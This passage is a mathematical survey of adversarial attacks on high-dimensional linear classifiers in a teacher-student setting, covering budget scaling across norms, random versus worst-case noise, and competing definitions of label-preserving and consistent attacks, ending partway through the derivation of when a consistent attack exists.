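# Label-preserving adversarial attacks on high-dimensional linear classifiers

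## Linear classifiers, small perturbations and high dimension

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each coordinate of an input by a weight, adding up the results and taking the sign of the total. As with far larger neural networks, someone who knows the weights can often reverse the classifier's answer by altering an input very slightly. This alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, or an attack. In one sense of the term, an attack is label-preserving if it leaves the input's true class unchanged, so that the new answer is wrong. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, calculated how common such attacks are when a linear rule generates the true labels and the classifier has learned from limited data. Their calculation builds on older facts about dot products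 in spaces with many dimensions.

### Scores, margins and the source of the labels

An input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness of $d$ pixels. A linear classifier has a weight vector $w$, also with $d$ entries. Its score is $\langle w, x\rangle = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and its answer is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the score's sign. The inputs with score zero form a flat surface, the decision boundary. The margin is the absolute value of the score, which is how much the score has to move before the answer changes. Some papers, including *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023), divide the margin by the length of $w$, which makes it the distance from $x$ to the boundary. Doubling all the weights doubles the undivided margin but doesn't change any answer or distance, so we can fix the length of $w$ at any convenient value.

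The score need not determine the label. A link function $\varphi$ is a non-decreasing function that maps the score to the probability of the label $+1$. The noiseless link jumps from 0 to 1 at score zero. The logit link, used in logistic regression, is $\varphi(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The probit link, $\varphi(t) = \tfrac12(1+\mathrm{erf}(t))$, amounts to adding Gaussian noise to the score before taking its sign. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, add an adjustable noise level to the probit link and recover the noiseless link as that level goes to zero. Under all three links, a classifier that picks the more likely label predicts the sign of its score. The link therefore affects how labels are generated and what the classifier learns from them, but not how an attacker flips the prediction of a fixed classifier.

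The theory uses two linear classifiers. Target weights $w_\star$ generate the labels, and an algorithm fits model weights $\hat w$ to $n$ labelled examples. This is usually called the teacher-student setting. It is useful for studying attacks because a known formula gives the true label at every point, including perturbed points, whereas we have no such formula for photographs.

By convention, the target weights have length $\sqrt d$, as do the model weights in the examples below. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance $I/d$, so their coordinates are independent with variance $1/d$ each. The squared length of an input is then a sum of $d$ terms that average $1/d$, so nearly every input has length close to 1. The target score has variance exactly 1.

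### What a budget buys

The $\ell_q$ norm measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$ as $\|\delta\|_q = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^q)^{1/q}$. With $q=2$ this is ordinary length. With $q=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single coordinate. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ may use any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_q \le \varepsilon$. Each norm has a dual, with exponent $q^*$ given by $1/q + 1/q^* = 1$: the 2-norm is its own dual, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values. Because the score is linear, the damage takes two lines to bound, the second by Hölder's inequality:

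$$\langle \hat w, x+\delta\rangle - \langle \hat w, x\rangle = \langle \hat w, \delta\rangle,$$

$$|\langle \hat w, \delta\rangle| \;\le\; \|\delta\|_q\,\|\hat w\|_{q^*} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\hat w\|_{q^*}.$$

The attacker can always reach this bound. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation is parallel to $\hat w$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of that coordinate's weight. So an unrestricted attack, which may change the true label, can bring the score of $x$ to the boundary exactly when $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_{q^*} \ge |\langle\hat w, x\rangle|$. Whether it can do so depends on the input only through its margin, and the same direction works for all inputs with the same predicted label.

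### Why dimension matters

For a weight vector of unit length and an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the worst-case perturbation changes the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by only about $\varepsilon$, because in high dimension a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt d$.

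With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the perturbation has 1% of the length of the input. The score has standard deviation 1 across inputs. Random noise of this size shifts it by about 0.01, while the attacker shifts it by 0.01 × 100 = 1, a full standard deviation. About 68% of a standard Gaussian lies within one standard deviation of zero, so the attacker can flip the answer on 68% of inputs. Random noise flips about 0.3%. The same arithmetic at other dimensions, with $\varepsilon$ still at 0.01, gives:

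| Dimension | Worst-case change in score | Answers flipped, worst case | Answers flipped, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | practically all | 0.3% |

Even noise as long as the input itself flips only a quarter of the answers, in any of these dimensions.

### Scaling the budget

The bottom row of the table shows why a theory for growing $d$ cannot hold $\varepsilon$ fixed. The attack changes every answer, whatever the training method, so the methods cannot be compared. A budget that shrinks too quickly is just as useless. With $\varepsilon = 1/d$ under the 2-norm, the worst change in score is $1/\sqrt d$, which vanishes as $d$ grows, so the error under attack converges to the error without one.

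The right rate follows from the size of the dual norm. Suppose the weights are spread out, with entries of order 1. Then

$$\|\hat w\|_{q^*} = d^{1/q^*}\Big(\tfrac1d\sum_i|\hat w_i|^{q^*}\Big)^{1/q^*},$$

and the bracket is an average that settles to a constant. The worst change in score, $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_{q^*}$, stays finite and non-zero if $\varepsilon = \tilde\varepsilon/d^{1/q^*}$ with the rescaled budget $\tilde\varepsilon$ held fixed. For $\ell_2$ this means $\varepsilon = \tilde\varepsilon/\sqrt d$, and for $\ell_\infty$ it means $\varepsilon = \tilde\varepsilon/d$. At $d=10{,}000$ and $\tilde\varepsilon=1$ the two budgets are 0.01 in total length and 0.0001 per coordinate. A typical coordinate of the input has size 0.01, so both come to about 1%, once of the whole input and once of each coordinate.

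Vilucchio and colleagues adopt this scaling for every $q > 1$, in line with earlier analyses of adversarial training. They exclude $q=1$ because its dual norm is the largest absolute weight. This maximum does not average out over the weights, and for Gaussian weights it grows slowly with $d$, like $\sqrt{2\ln d}$.

The scaling also clears up what looks like a contradiction between norms. At equal $\varepsilon$ the $\ell_\infty$ attack is the stronger one. Any perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ has all its coordinates below $\varepsilon$, so the $\ell_\infty$ attacker has every option of the $\ell_2$ attacker and many more. Yet Vilucchio and colleagues, who set budgets by $\tilde\varepsilon$ and vary the number of training examples per dimension, find higher robust errors under $\ell_2$ attacks than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Both statements are true, because equal $\tilde\varepsilon$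 means very unequal $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\tilde\varepsilon/d$ describes a cube, and the corners of that cube lie at distance $\sqrt d\cdot\tilde\varepsilon/d = \tilde\varepsilon/\sqrt d$ from its centre, which is exactly the $\ell_2$ budget. The cube fits inside the ball and touches it only at the corners. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker does best at the corner nearest to the direction of $\hat w$ and loses the cosine of the angle between the two, which is

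$$\frac{\|\hat w\|_1}{\sqrt d\,\|\hat w\|_2} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$$

for Gaussian weights. At $\tilde\varepsilon = 1$ the $\ell_2$ attacker flips 68% of answers and the $\ell_\infty$ attacker 57.5%. At equal $\varepsilon$ and $d = 10{,}000$, on the other hand, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves the score about 80 times as far.

The factor depends on how much the weights vary in magnitude. If they all have the same magnitude, $\hat w$ points at a corner of the cube and the two attacks are equally effective. If only one weight is nonzero, the cosine falls to $1/\sqrt d$ and the $\ell_\infty$ attack at this scaling has almost no effect.

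### The linear explanation

When Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, in work from 2013 and 2014, the common guess was that the networks were too nonlinear and had overfitted. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed instead that they were too linear. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a sensible classifier should not react if every pixel changes by less than that. But if $n$ pixels have weights of average size $m$, moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of its weight raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase grows in proportion to $n$, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. In the notation above, $\varepsilon m n$ is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the dual-norm bound for $\ell_\infty$.

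"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method for neural networks, which replaces the weights with the gradient of the training cost with respect to the input and takes its sign. For logistic regression, this gives the exact worst-case perturbation for a given limit on the change to each pixel. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error when pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 were perturbed by $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The change is visible. The paper's justification is that the images are nearly black and white and people can still read them without trouble.

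The experiment shows that the effect does not require nonlinearity. The evidence that near-linear behaviour also causes the effect in deep networks is less direct. The linear attack, which takes little computation, fooled a deep maxout network on 89.4% of test digits. Mistakes also carried over between models. When the maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

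Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, disputed the diagnosis and blamed classifiers that are too inflexible for their task. In their toy example, each image shows a vertical or a horizontal line, with a faint constant added to every pixel in one class and subtracted in the other. A linear classifier reaches perfect accuracy by summing the brightness, but a faint change in brightness changes its answer. For four-pixel images, they give a quadratic classifier that depends on the line's orientation, and only a large perturbation changes its answer. They also tested classifiers that separate real images of the digits 4 and 5, scaled to length 1. A linear support vector machine had 7.0% test error and an average distance of 0.08 from image to boundary, while a more flexible version had 0.5% error and a distance of 0.32.

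The two views are closer than they seem, since Goodfellow and colleagues also hold that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations. The 2015 analysis adds a bound on how robust an accurate linear classifier can be, set by the distance between the average inputs of the two classes. High dimension explains why a perturbation in the worst direction changes the classifier's output so much more than a random one of the same size, but it does not by itself explain why the boundary lies close to the data.

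### Random against worst-case noise

Fawzi and colleagues proved that random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's output, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If a 1% chance of a change is allowed, their constants give a ratio between roughly $0.31\sqrt d$ and $1.07\sqrt d$, or 9 and 30 for digit images of 784 pixels. For the linear model on 4s and 5s, the values were 0.97 for random noise and 0.08 for attacks, a ratio of 12.

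An attacker can also succeed without knowing the exact worst direction. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) confined the attacker to a random subspace of dimension $m$ within an input space of dimension $d$, and found that the perturbation needed to change the classifier's output grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 100 random directions out of 10,000, the attacker in the worked example needs a perturbation 10% of the input's length instead of 1%. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve little. They treated Goodfellow's claim about linearity as a separate conjecture.

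*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the comparison to other norms. For weights in a random direction, the gap is of order $\sqrt d$ for every norm except $\ell_1$, where it has an extra logarithmic factor. The constant for $\ell_\infty$ is again $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. This scaling can fail when the weights are sparse. If a classifier uses only one coordinate, random $\ell_\infty$ noise is about as harmful as the worst case, because the problem is one-dimensional.

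Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied how likely random noise is to reveal the weakness. If noise fills a ball whose radius is $k$ times the distance to a flat boundary, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most $\tfrac12(1-1/k^2)^{d/2}$. At $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, this bound is below one in $10^{22}$. At $k = 100 = \sqrt d$, it is 0.30, which agrees with the older results. Testing a classifier with random noise can therefore miss a weakness that an attacker finds immediately.

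Their experiments support the theory's qualitative prediction better than its numerical ones. In image classifiers trained on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, about 90% of test images had an adversarial perturbation. The team tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images. With noise up to five times the length of the attack, 2.6% of the images changed predicted class at least once, and with noise up to ten times the length, 41% did. A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions would allow about 0.02% in the second case. Curved boundaries could explain the difference, and so could attacks that were longer than the shortest possible.

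Sutton and colleagues also find that the exponential rarity disappears when the typical distance from the data to the boundary shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. This happens in the Gaussian setting used here, where the score is of order 1 and the weight vector has length $\sqrt d$, so the boundary is at a distance of about $1/\sqrt d$. This is why the last column of the table stays at 0.3%.

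Dohmatob and colleagues point to proofs from 2020 and 2021 that deep networks with random weights and piecewise-linear (ReLU) units, like linear classifiers, have adversarial perturbations about $\sqrt d$ times shorter than the input. These proofs support the linear account for networks before training, but they don't establish how much of a trained network's vulnerability has the same origin. Rival accounts remain, including "boundary tilting", a geometric critique that attributes the vulnerability to the angle of the boundary relative to the data.

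## What counts as keeping the true label

An unrestricted attack only has to change the model's answer. Whether the new answer is wrong depends on the true label of the perturbed input, which may differ from the label of the original. Some researchers assume that a small perturbation never changes the true label, while others include a condition on the target in the definition. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same perturbation, even with two coordinates and straight boundaries.

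### A two-dimensional example

Let the target weights be $w_\star=(1,0)$ and the model weights $\hat w=(0.6,0.8)$. Both vectors have length 1, so the absolute value of a score is the distance to the corresponding decision boundary. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate. The alignment $c$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is 0.6.

The input $x=(0.2,\,0.5)$ has a target score of 0.2 and a model score of $0.6\times0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.52$. Both are positive, so the model is correct. The shortest way to change its prediction is to move $x$ a distance of 0.52 straight towards the model's boundary, which it meets at $(-0.112,\,0.084)$. This point is already past the target's boundary, so the true label there is $-1$. Just beyond it the model also predicts $-1$, so it is still correct after the attack.

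To keep the true label, an attacker has to keep the first coordinate positive. The shortest path then heads toward the origin, where the two boundaries cross. An attacker who wants to keep the target's score at exactly 0.2 can change only the second coordinate, which requires a longer move. Pushing the first coordinate just below zero is a much smaller change that also produces an error, because the true label changes while the model still outputs $+1$.

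| Condition | Shortest length | End point | Model's answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer changes | 0.52 | (−0.112, 0.084) | −1 | −1 |
| Answer changes, true label doesn't | 0.54 | (0, 0) | −1 | +1 |
| Answer changes, target score moves by at most 0.1 | 0.58 | (0.1, −0.075) | −1 | +1 |
| Answer changes, target score doesn't | 0.65 | (0.2, −0.15) | −1 | +1 |
| Perturbed input is misclassified | 0.20 | (0, 0.5) | +1 | −1 |

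The end points are limits, and the last two columns describe what happens just past them. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can make the model err while keeping the true label, but not while keeping the score.

### Assuming that the label stays the same

The most common definition limits the size of the perturbation and assumes the original label stays correct everywhere within that limit. The argument from 8-bit images by Goodfellow and colleagues supports this assumption only for changes more than 60 times smaller than those in their own attack on handwritten digits.

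*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) argues that this assumption creates a false conflict between accuracy and robustness. If two inputs with different true labels lie closer together than the budget, a classifier that gets both right has to change its answer between them, and the common definition counts it as vulnerable. In some of the paper's example images, changing 4.5% of the pixels changes what the image shows.

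They also show that the assumption is harmless if a Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely label at every point, never changes its label within distance $\varepsilon$ of any input that can occur. Training against all perturbations of that size then still leads to a Bayes classifier, given unlimited data and no limit on the kind of classifier. Without this margin condition, a large enough weight on robustness leads to a less accurate classifier.

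Suggala and colleagues tested this on 100,000 points drawn from two separated squares in the plane. The more likely label in each square had probability 0.7, so no classifier could have an error below 0.3. The squares had a margin of 1 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Linear classifiers trained against perturbations of up to 1 kept the error at 0.3, but training against larger perturbations could raise it.

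Gaussian inputs never satisfy the margin condition, because some of them always lie close to the target's boundary. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies suggesting that the photographs in CIFAR-10 also violate the condition for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations above 0.1, which are larger than those researchers typically use. Suggala and colleagues leave open whether the photographs satisfy it for perturbations of the usual size.

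### Comparing with the true label

Their own definition uses a base classifier $g$, which supplies the true label. For image recognition, the base classifier is human vision. A perturbation $\delta$ within the budget is adversarial for a model with score $f$ if

$$\operatorname{sign} f(x)=g(x),\qquad g(x+\delta)=g(x),\qquad \operatorname{sign} f(x+\delta)\neq g(x).$$

The middle condition is label preservation. The first condition excludes inputs that the model already gets wrong, which Suggala and colleagues treat as ordinary errors. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the same middle condition but counts the zero perturbation as adversarial if the model is already wrong at $x$. The paper also excludes perturbations that lead outside the set of meaningful inputs, where the classifier has no label to predict.

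If the base classifier is a Bayes classifier, accuracy and robustness do not conflict, even without a margin condition. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimizing ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial error gives a Bayes classifier. But an accurate model can still be vulnerable. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier for two Gaussian clouds in which only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates carry information. The classifier has the right weights on those coordinates and a weight of size $1/\sqrt{d-k}$ on each of the others. When the clouds are far enough apart, its ordinary error is within 2 percentage points of the best possible. Yet at least 95% of inputs have a label-preserving attack once the attacker can change each coordinate by $2\|w_\star\|_2^2/\sqrt{d-k}$, where $w_\star$ is the centre of one cloud. Changing only the uninformative coordinates does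 not affect the base classifier's score.

In the two-dimensional example, the model's boundary is 0.52 away from the input and the target's is 0.2 away. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that an adversarial example exists whenever the target's boundary is farther away than the model's, since the attacker can then cross the model's boundary without reaching the target's. The two distances here don't meet this condition, but a label-preserving attack still exists because the two weight vectors point in different directions.

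Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classify definitions by what they compare the model's new answer $h(x')$ with. Here $h$ is the model, $c$ is the true labelling and $x'$ is the perturbed input:

- "Prediction change" compares it with the model's old answer, $h(x)$.
- "Corrupted instance" compares it with the original true label, $c(x)$.
- "Error region" compares it with the true label of the perturbed input, $c(x')$.

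The three definitions agree if the model is right on every original input and no permitted perturbation changes the true label. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees a misclassification. Under it, a model identical to the target has no adversarial examples, though the same model may count as highly vulnerable under the other two. But the error-region definition does not require the perturbation to keep the true label, so it also covers the last row of the table, where the true label changes and the model's prediction does not.

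The definitions can differ greatly in the number of changes they require. Diochnos and colleagues compare them on random strings of bits, where the target and the model each answer "true" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. If the model's list has $|h|$ bits and the target's has $|c|$, changing the model's answer takes $|h|/2+2^{-|h|}$ bit flips on average. Reaching the error region, where the model and the target disagree, takes at most $1+\min(|h|,|c|)$ on average. With 100 bits on the model's list and 10 on the target's, changing the answer takes about 50 flips, while reaching the error region takes at most 11. A few flips can make the correct answer "true" while the model still answers "false", so the model can seem robust if we count only changes in its answer.

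They also prove that, on uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, flipping about $1.17\sqrt n$ bits (117 when $n = 10{,}000$) raises the error of any classifier from 1% to 50%. Since the result allows flips that change the true label, it does not give a bound for label-preserving attacks.

With only two classes, requiring $h(x')$ to differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ rules out flips of the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the risk under this requirement "strong" adversarial risk and equate it with the definition of Suggala and colleagues, who also subtract the ordinary error.

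### Requiring the same score

The condition used by Vilucchio and colleagues is stricter. A perturbation within the budget is a consistent attack if it changes the model's answer and leaves the target's score exactly as it was. For a linear target,

$$\langle w_\star, x+\delta\rangle=\langle w_\star, x\rangle \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \langle w_\star,\delta\rangle=0,$$

so the perturbation must be orthogonal to the target weights.

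Every consistent attack preserves the label, because equal scores have equal signs, but an attack can preserve the label without being consistent. In the two-dimensional example, moving $x$ to $(0.05,\,-0.05)$, a perturbation of length 0.57, gives a model score of $-0.01$ and so changes the model's answer. The target score stays positive, so the label is preserved, but it falls from 0.2 to 0.05, so the attack is not consistent.

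The stricter condition simplifies the mathematics. A label-preserving attacker may move an input towards the target's boundary but not across it, so the permitted perturbations depend on where the input lies. A consistent attacker can use the same perturbations for every input, those within the budget and orthogonal to $w_\star$. The best of these perturbations shifts the model's score equally far for all inputs.

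When labels are noisy, the target's score sets only the probability of each label. With the logit link, a score of 0.2 gives the label $+1$ a probability of 0.55. A consistent attack leaves this probability unchanged, but a new label drawn for the perturbed input would still differ from the original one about 49.5% of the time. Vilucchio and colleagues avoid this extra randomness by drawing one label for the original input and comparing the model's prediction on the perturbed input with that label. A label-preserving attack in the looser sense may change the probabilities, as long as the more likely label stays the same.

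*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) examines perturbations that do change those probabilities. Adversarial training gives each perturbed input the label of the original input. If the perturbation has shifted the true label probabilities, the assigned labels are no longer distributed according to them, which adds label noise to the training set. The paper measures the shift by total variation distance, which for two labels is the difference in the probability of $+1$. This distance is zero for a consistent attack. In the example, the shortest unrestricted attack lowers the probability of $+1$ from 0.55 to 0.47, a distance of 0.08.

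The 2025 version of the paper by Vilucchio and colleagues defined invariance through the label probability, and the 2026 version defines it through the score. The two conditions are equivalent for the logit and probit links because these are strictly increasing. The noiseless link takes only the values 0 and 1, so a perturbation that keeps the label also keeps the probability, even if it isn't orthogonal to $w_\star$. But the 2025 version derived orthogonality for every monotonic link, including the noiseless one. Defining invariance through the score removes this error.

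The correction matters because the paper states its main formulas for a noiseless target. These formulas describe attacks that keep the score, so they give a lower bound on vulnerability to attacks that keep only the label. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation.

### Limiting the change along the signal

Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, had already proposed a condition between an unrestricted attack and exact invariance. In their model, each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud, and the signal direction $\mu_0$ is the direction from one centre to the other. A "strong adversarial example" changes the classifier's answer with a perturbation $v$ that satisfies two limits,

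$$\|v\|_2\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\langle v,\mu_0\rangle|\le\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ denotes the second budget, a number, rather than the perturbation. The signal direction takes the place of the target weights. Setting $\delta=0$ gives consistent attacks, because the label probabilities in this model depend only on the position along $\mu_0$.

If $\theta$ is the angle between the model weights and the signal, the largest change in the score of a model with unit weights is

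$$g=\beta\cos\theta+\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-\beta^2}\,\sin\theta,\qquad \beta=\min(\varepsilon\cos\theta,\ \delta).$$

The attacker moves as far along the signal as is useful and permitted, and uses the remaining budget at right angles to it. With $\cos\theta=0.6$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.584$, this gives $0.06+0.46=0.52$, which matches the model score in the two-dimensional example.

Shi and Ding set $\varepsilon$ to a fixed fraction of the typical length of the noise in an input. They find that a classifier can resist unrestricted attacks of that size only if the distance between the classes grows like $\sqrt d$. A classifier can resist strong adversarial examples when that distance is fixed, but only if it is very closely aligned with the signal.

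In their experiments the inputs have 361 coordinates with noise of standard deviation 1. With class centres at distance 2 from the midpoint, $\varepsilon=5.7$ and $\delta=0.6$, their formulas give the ideal classifier an error of 2.3% without an attack, practically 100% under unrestricted attacks and 8.1% under strong ones. A classifier with $\cos\theta=0.95$ has nearly the same error without an attack, 2.9%, but 67% under strong attacks. Most of the attack's effect comes from the small part of this classifier's weight vector that is orthogonal to the signal.

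Shi and Ding trained linear support vector machines on 4,000 examples, and the results closely matched the formulas. When a single coordinate carried the signal, keeping only the ten largest weights brought the error under strong attacks close to the ideal. The same method failed when they spread the signal evenly over all coordinates. The two problems differ only by a rotation of the axes, so the improvement came from knowing that the signal was sparse in the original coordinates.

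Shi and Ding's condition does not guarantee an unchanged label, since an input closer to the ideal boundary than $\delta$ can cross it. These crossings account for the whole increase in the ideal classifier's error from 2.3% to 8.1%, because that classifier changes its answer only when the more likely label changes. Shi and Ding recommend keeping $\delta$ below the distance from a class centre to the boundary, since a larger shift would carry more than half of a class across. This limit reduces the number of inputs that can cross, but some still can.

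### Where the word "consistent" comes from

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, use the phrase "label-preserving consistent perturbations" for changes such as small rotations of an image. They contrast their setting with earlier work in which the perturbation is large enough to change the true label. Part of their analysis concerns noiseless linear regression, where the label is the target's score, so keeping one means keeping the other. In classification, the label is only the sign of the score, so a perturbation can change the score without changing the label.

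Vilucchio and colleagues trace the idea through this paper, work by Donhauser and colleagues from 2021 on classifiers that fit their training data exactly, and work by Balcan and colleagues from 2023 on reliable learning. They describe all three as studying "proper" adversarial examples, which must preserve the Bayes classifier's label but not necessarily the score. They describe a 2022 paper by Clarysse and colleagues as using perturbations along the signal in a noiseless setting. Such a perturbation keeps the label if it stops short of the target's boundary, but it can never be consistent, because moving along the signal changes the score.

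In the title of Dohmatob's 2024 paper, *Consistent adversarially robust linear classification*, "consistent" refers to statistical consistency, not label preservation. A method is statistically consistent if its error approaches the best possible value as the sample grows. Vilucchio and colleagues use "inconsistent" in two senses. Their formal definition applies it to any perturbation that fails one of the two conditions for a consistent attack. But when they compare "consistent" and "inconsistent" errors, they drop the condition on the target, so the "inconsistent" group contains every perturbation within the budget, including the consistent ones. "Unrestricted" is a clearer word for this group.

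### Objections to the definitions

Definitions that refer to a target are hard to apply to real data, because the true rule is unknown. Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a risk and estimating it are separate tasks. A simpler definition may serve as an approximation when we can't look up the true label of a new point. Suggala and colleagues suggest querying the base classifier, or replacing it with a model trained on a large amount of related data. But the replacement makes errors of its own, so an attack that preserves its label may not preserve the true one.

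In their experiments on images of digits and clothing, Vilucchio and colleagues fit a linear classifier to random features of the images and use it to assign the true labels, so the true label is known at every perturbed point. The experiments can show whether the theory holds for real images as well as Gaussian inputs. But because the target is a linear rule in a space the researchers constructed, the experiments don't show which perturbations would change a person's judgement.

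Exact invariance of the score also excludes attacks that most people would count as label-preserving. An input far from the target's boundary can lose a little of its score and still clearly belong to the same class. Vilucchio and colleagues propose allowing score changes smaller than some tolerance $\eta$. For a linear target this is essentially the second budget of Shi and Ding, with $\eta=\delta\sqrt d$ when the target weights have length $\sqrt d$. Like that budget, it allows the label to change near the boundary, so a definition with a tolerance would still need a separate condition on the label. Exact invariance requires no choice of tolerance and preserves the label probabilities under every link, but the absence of a consistent attack does not rule out a label-preserving one.

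The hardest objection to answer is that human judgements of sameness don't follow a flat surface. Shi and Ding show two altered images of a handwritten 1, each at a distance of about 2.3 from the original. An attack algorithm made one, which fools a neural network although a person still sees a 1. Shi and Ding made the other by hand so that a person would no longer call it a 1. A limit on the size of the change cannot separate the two images, and nobody knows how to draw a hyperplane that would. A target with two labels also has no label for images that people can't classify. Drawing on experiments with people who had little time to look, Diochnos and colleagues note that some altered images are so confusing that "I do not know" is a plausible answer.

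Shi and Ding suggest defining the signal direction separately at each input, as the direction in which the ratio of the two classes' probability densities changes fastest. For their Gaussian clouds, this direction is the same everywhere. For distributions where it varies, a perturbation at right angles to it keeps the ratio constant only if the perturbation is very small. A larger one can move the input towards the other class without exceeding the second budget.

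## When a consistent attack exists

A consistent attack does not change the target's score, so it can exploit only the component of the model's weights orthogonal to the target weights. A classifier trained on limited data almost always has such a component. Vilucchio and colleagues derive an exact condition for when it is large enough to flip the classifier's prediction on a given input.

### Deriving the condition

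Any model weights are the sum of a multiple of $w_\star$ and a remainder orthogonal to it:

$$\hat w = m\,w_\star+\hat w_\perp,\qquad m=\frac{\langle w_\star,\hat w\rangle}{d},\qquad \langle w_\star,\hat w_\perp\rangle=0.$$

A consistent perturbation satisfies $\langle w_\star,\delta\rangle=0$, so the first term contributes nothing and the score changes by $\langle\hat w_\perp,\delta\rangle$. To flip the answer, this change must oppose the sign of the score and be at least as large as the margin $|\langle\hat w,x\rangle|$. The sign is no obstacle: if the constraints allow $\delta$, they also allow $-\delta$. The attacker therefore only needs to know the largest possible change, which is

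$$\max_{\|\delta\|_q\le\varepsilon,\ \langle w_\star,\delta\rangle=0}\langle\hat w,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon D,\qquad D=\min_{\mu}\|\hat w-\mu w_\star\|_{q^*}.$$

Here $D$ is the dual-norm distance from $\hat w$ to the line through the origin and $w_\star$. A consistent attack on $x$ exists if and only if

$$\varepsilon D\ \ge\ |\langle\hat w,x\rangle|.$$

If the two sides are equal, the attack moves the score exactly to zero, and whether the prediction flips depends on how the classifier breaks ties. For Gaussian inputs this case has probability zero. If $\hat w$ is parallel to $w_\star$, then $D=0$ and no budget is enough.

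Vilucchio and colleagues take the formula for the maximum from standard results in convex analysis. Lagrange duality gives a short proof. Attach a multiplier $\mu$ to the orthogonality constraint. For every permitted $\delta$ and every $\mu$,

$$\langle\hat w,\delta\rangle=\langle\hat w-\mu w_\star,\delta\rangle\le\varepsilon\|\hat w-\mu w_\star\|_{q^*},$$

because the added term is zero and Hölder's inequality bounds the rest. The bound holds for all $\mu$, so it holds for the $\mu$ that makes it smallest. This shows that the attacker can't do better than $\varepsilon D$.

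To show that the attacker can reach $\varepsilon D$, let $\mu_0$ be the minimizing value, let $v=\hat w-\mu_0w_\star$, and choose the perturbation that makes Hölder's inequality an equality for $v$:

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\left(\frac{|v_i|}{\|v\|_{q^*}}\right)^{q^*-1}.$$

The perturbation $\delta$ has size $\varepsilon$ and satisfies $\langle v,\delta\rangle=\varepsilon\|v\|_{q^*}=\varepsilon D$. It is also orthogonal to $w_\star$, because the derivative of $\|\hat w-\mu w_\star\|_{q^*}$ with respect to $\mu$ at $\mu_0$ is $-\langle w_\star,\delta\rangle/\varepsilon$, and this is zero since $\mu_0$ minimizes the norm. So $\delta$ is consistent and changes the model's score by $\varepsilon D$.

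This argument covers budgets with $1<q<\infty$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the dual norm has corners wherever a coordinate of $v$ is zero. The attacker can then set the corresponding coordinates of $\delta$ to any values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ without affecting $\langle v,\delta\rangle$, and a suitable choice makes the perturbation orthogonal.

### Why the norm matters

Under the 2-norm, the nearest point on the line is the ordinary projection $m\,w_\star$. The distance is therefore

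$$D=\|\hat w_\perp\|_2=\|\hat w\|_2\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

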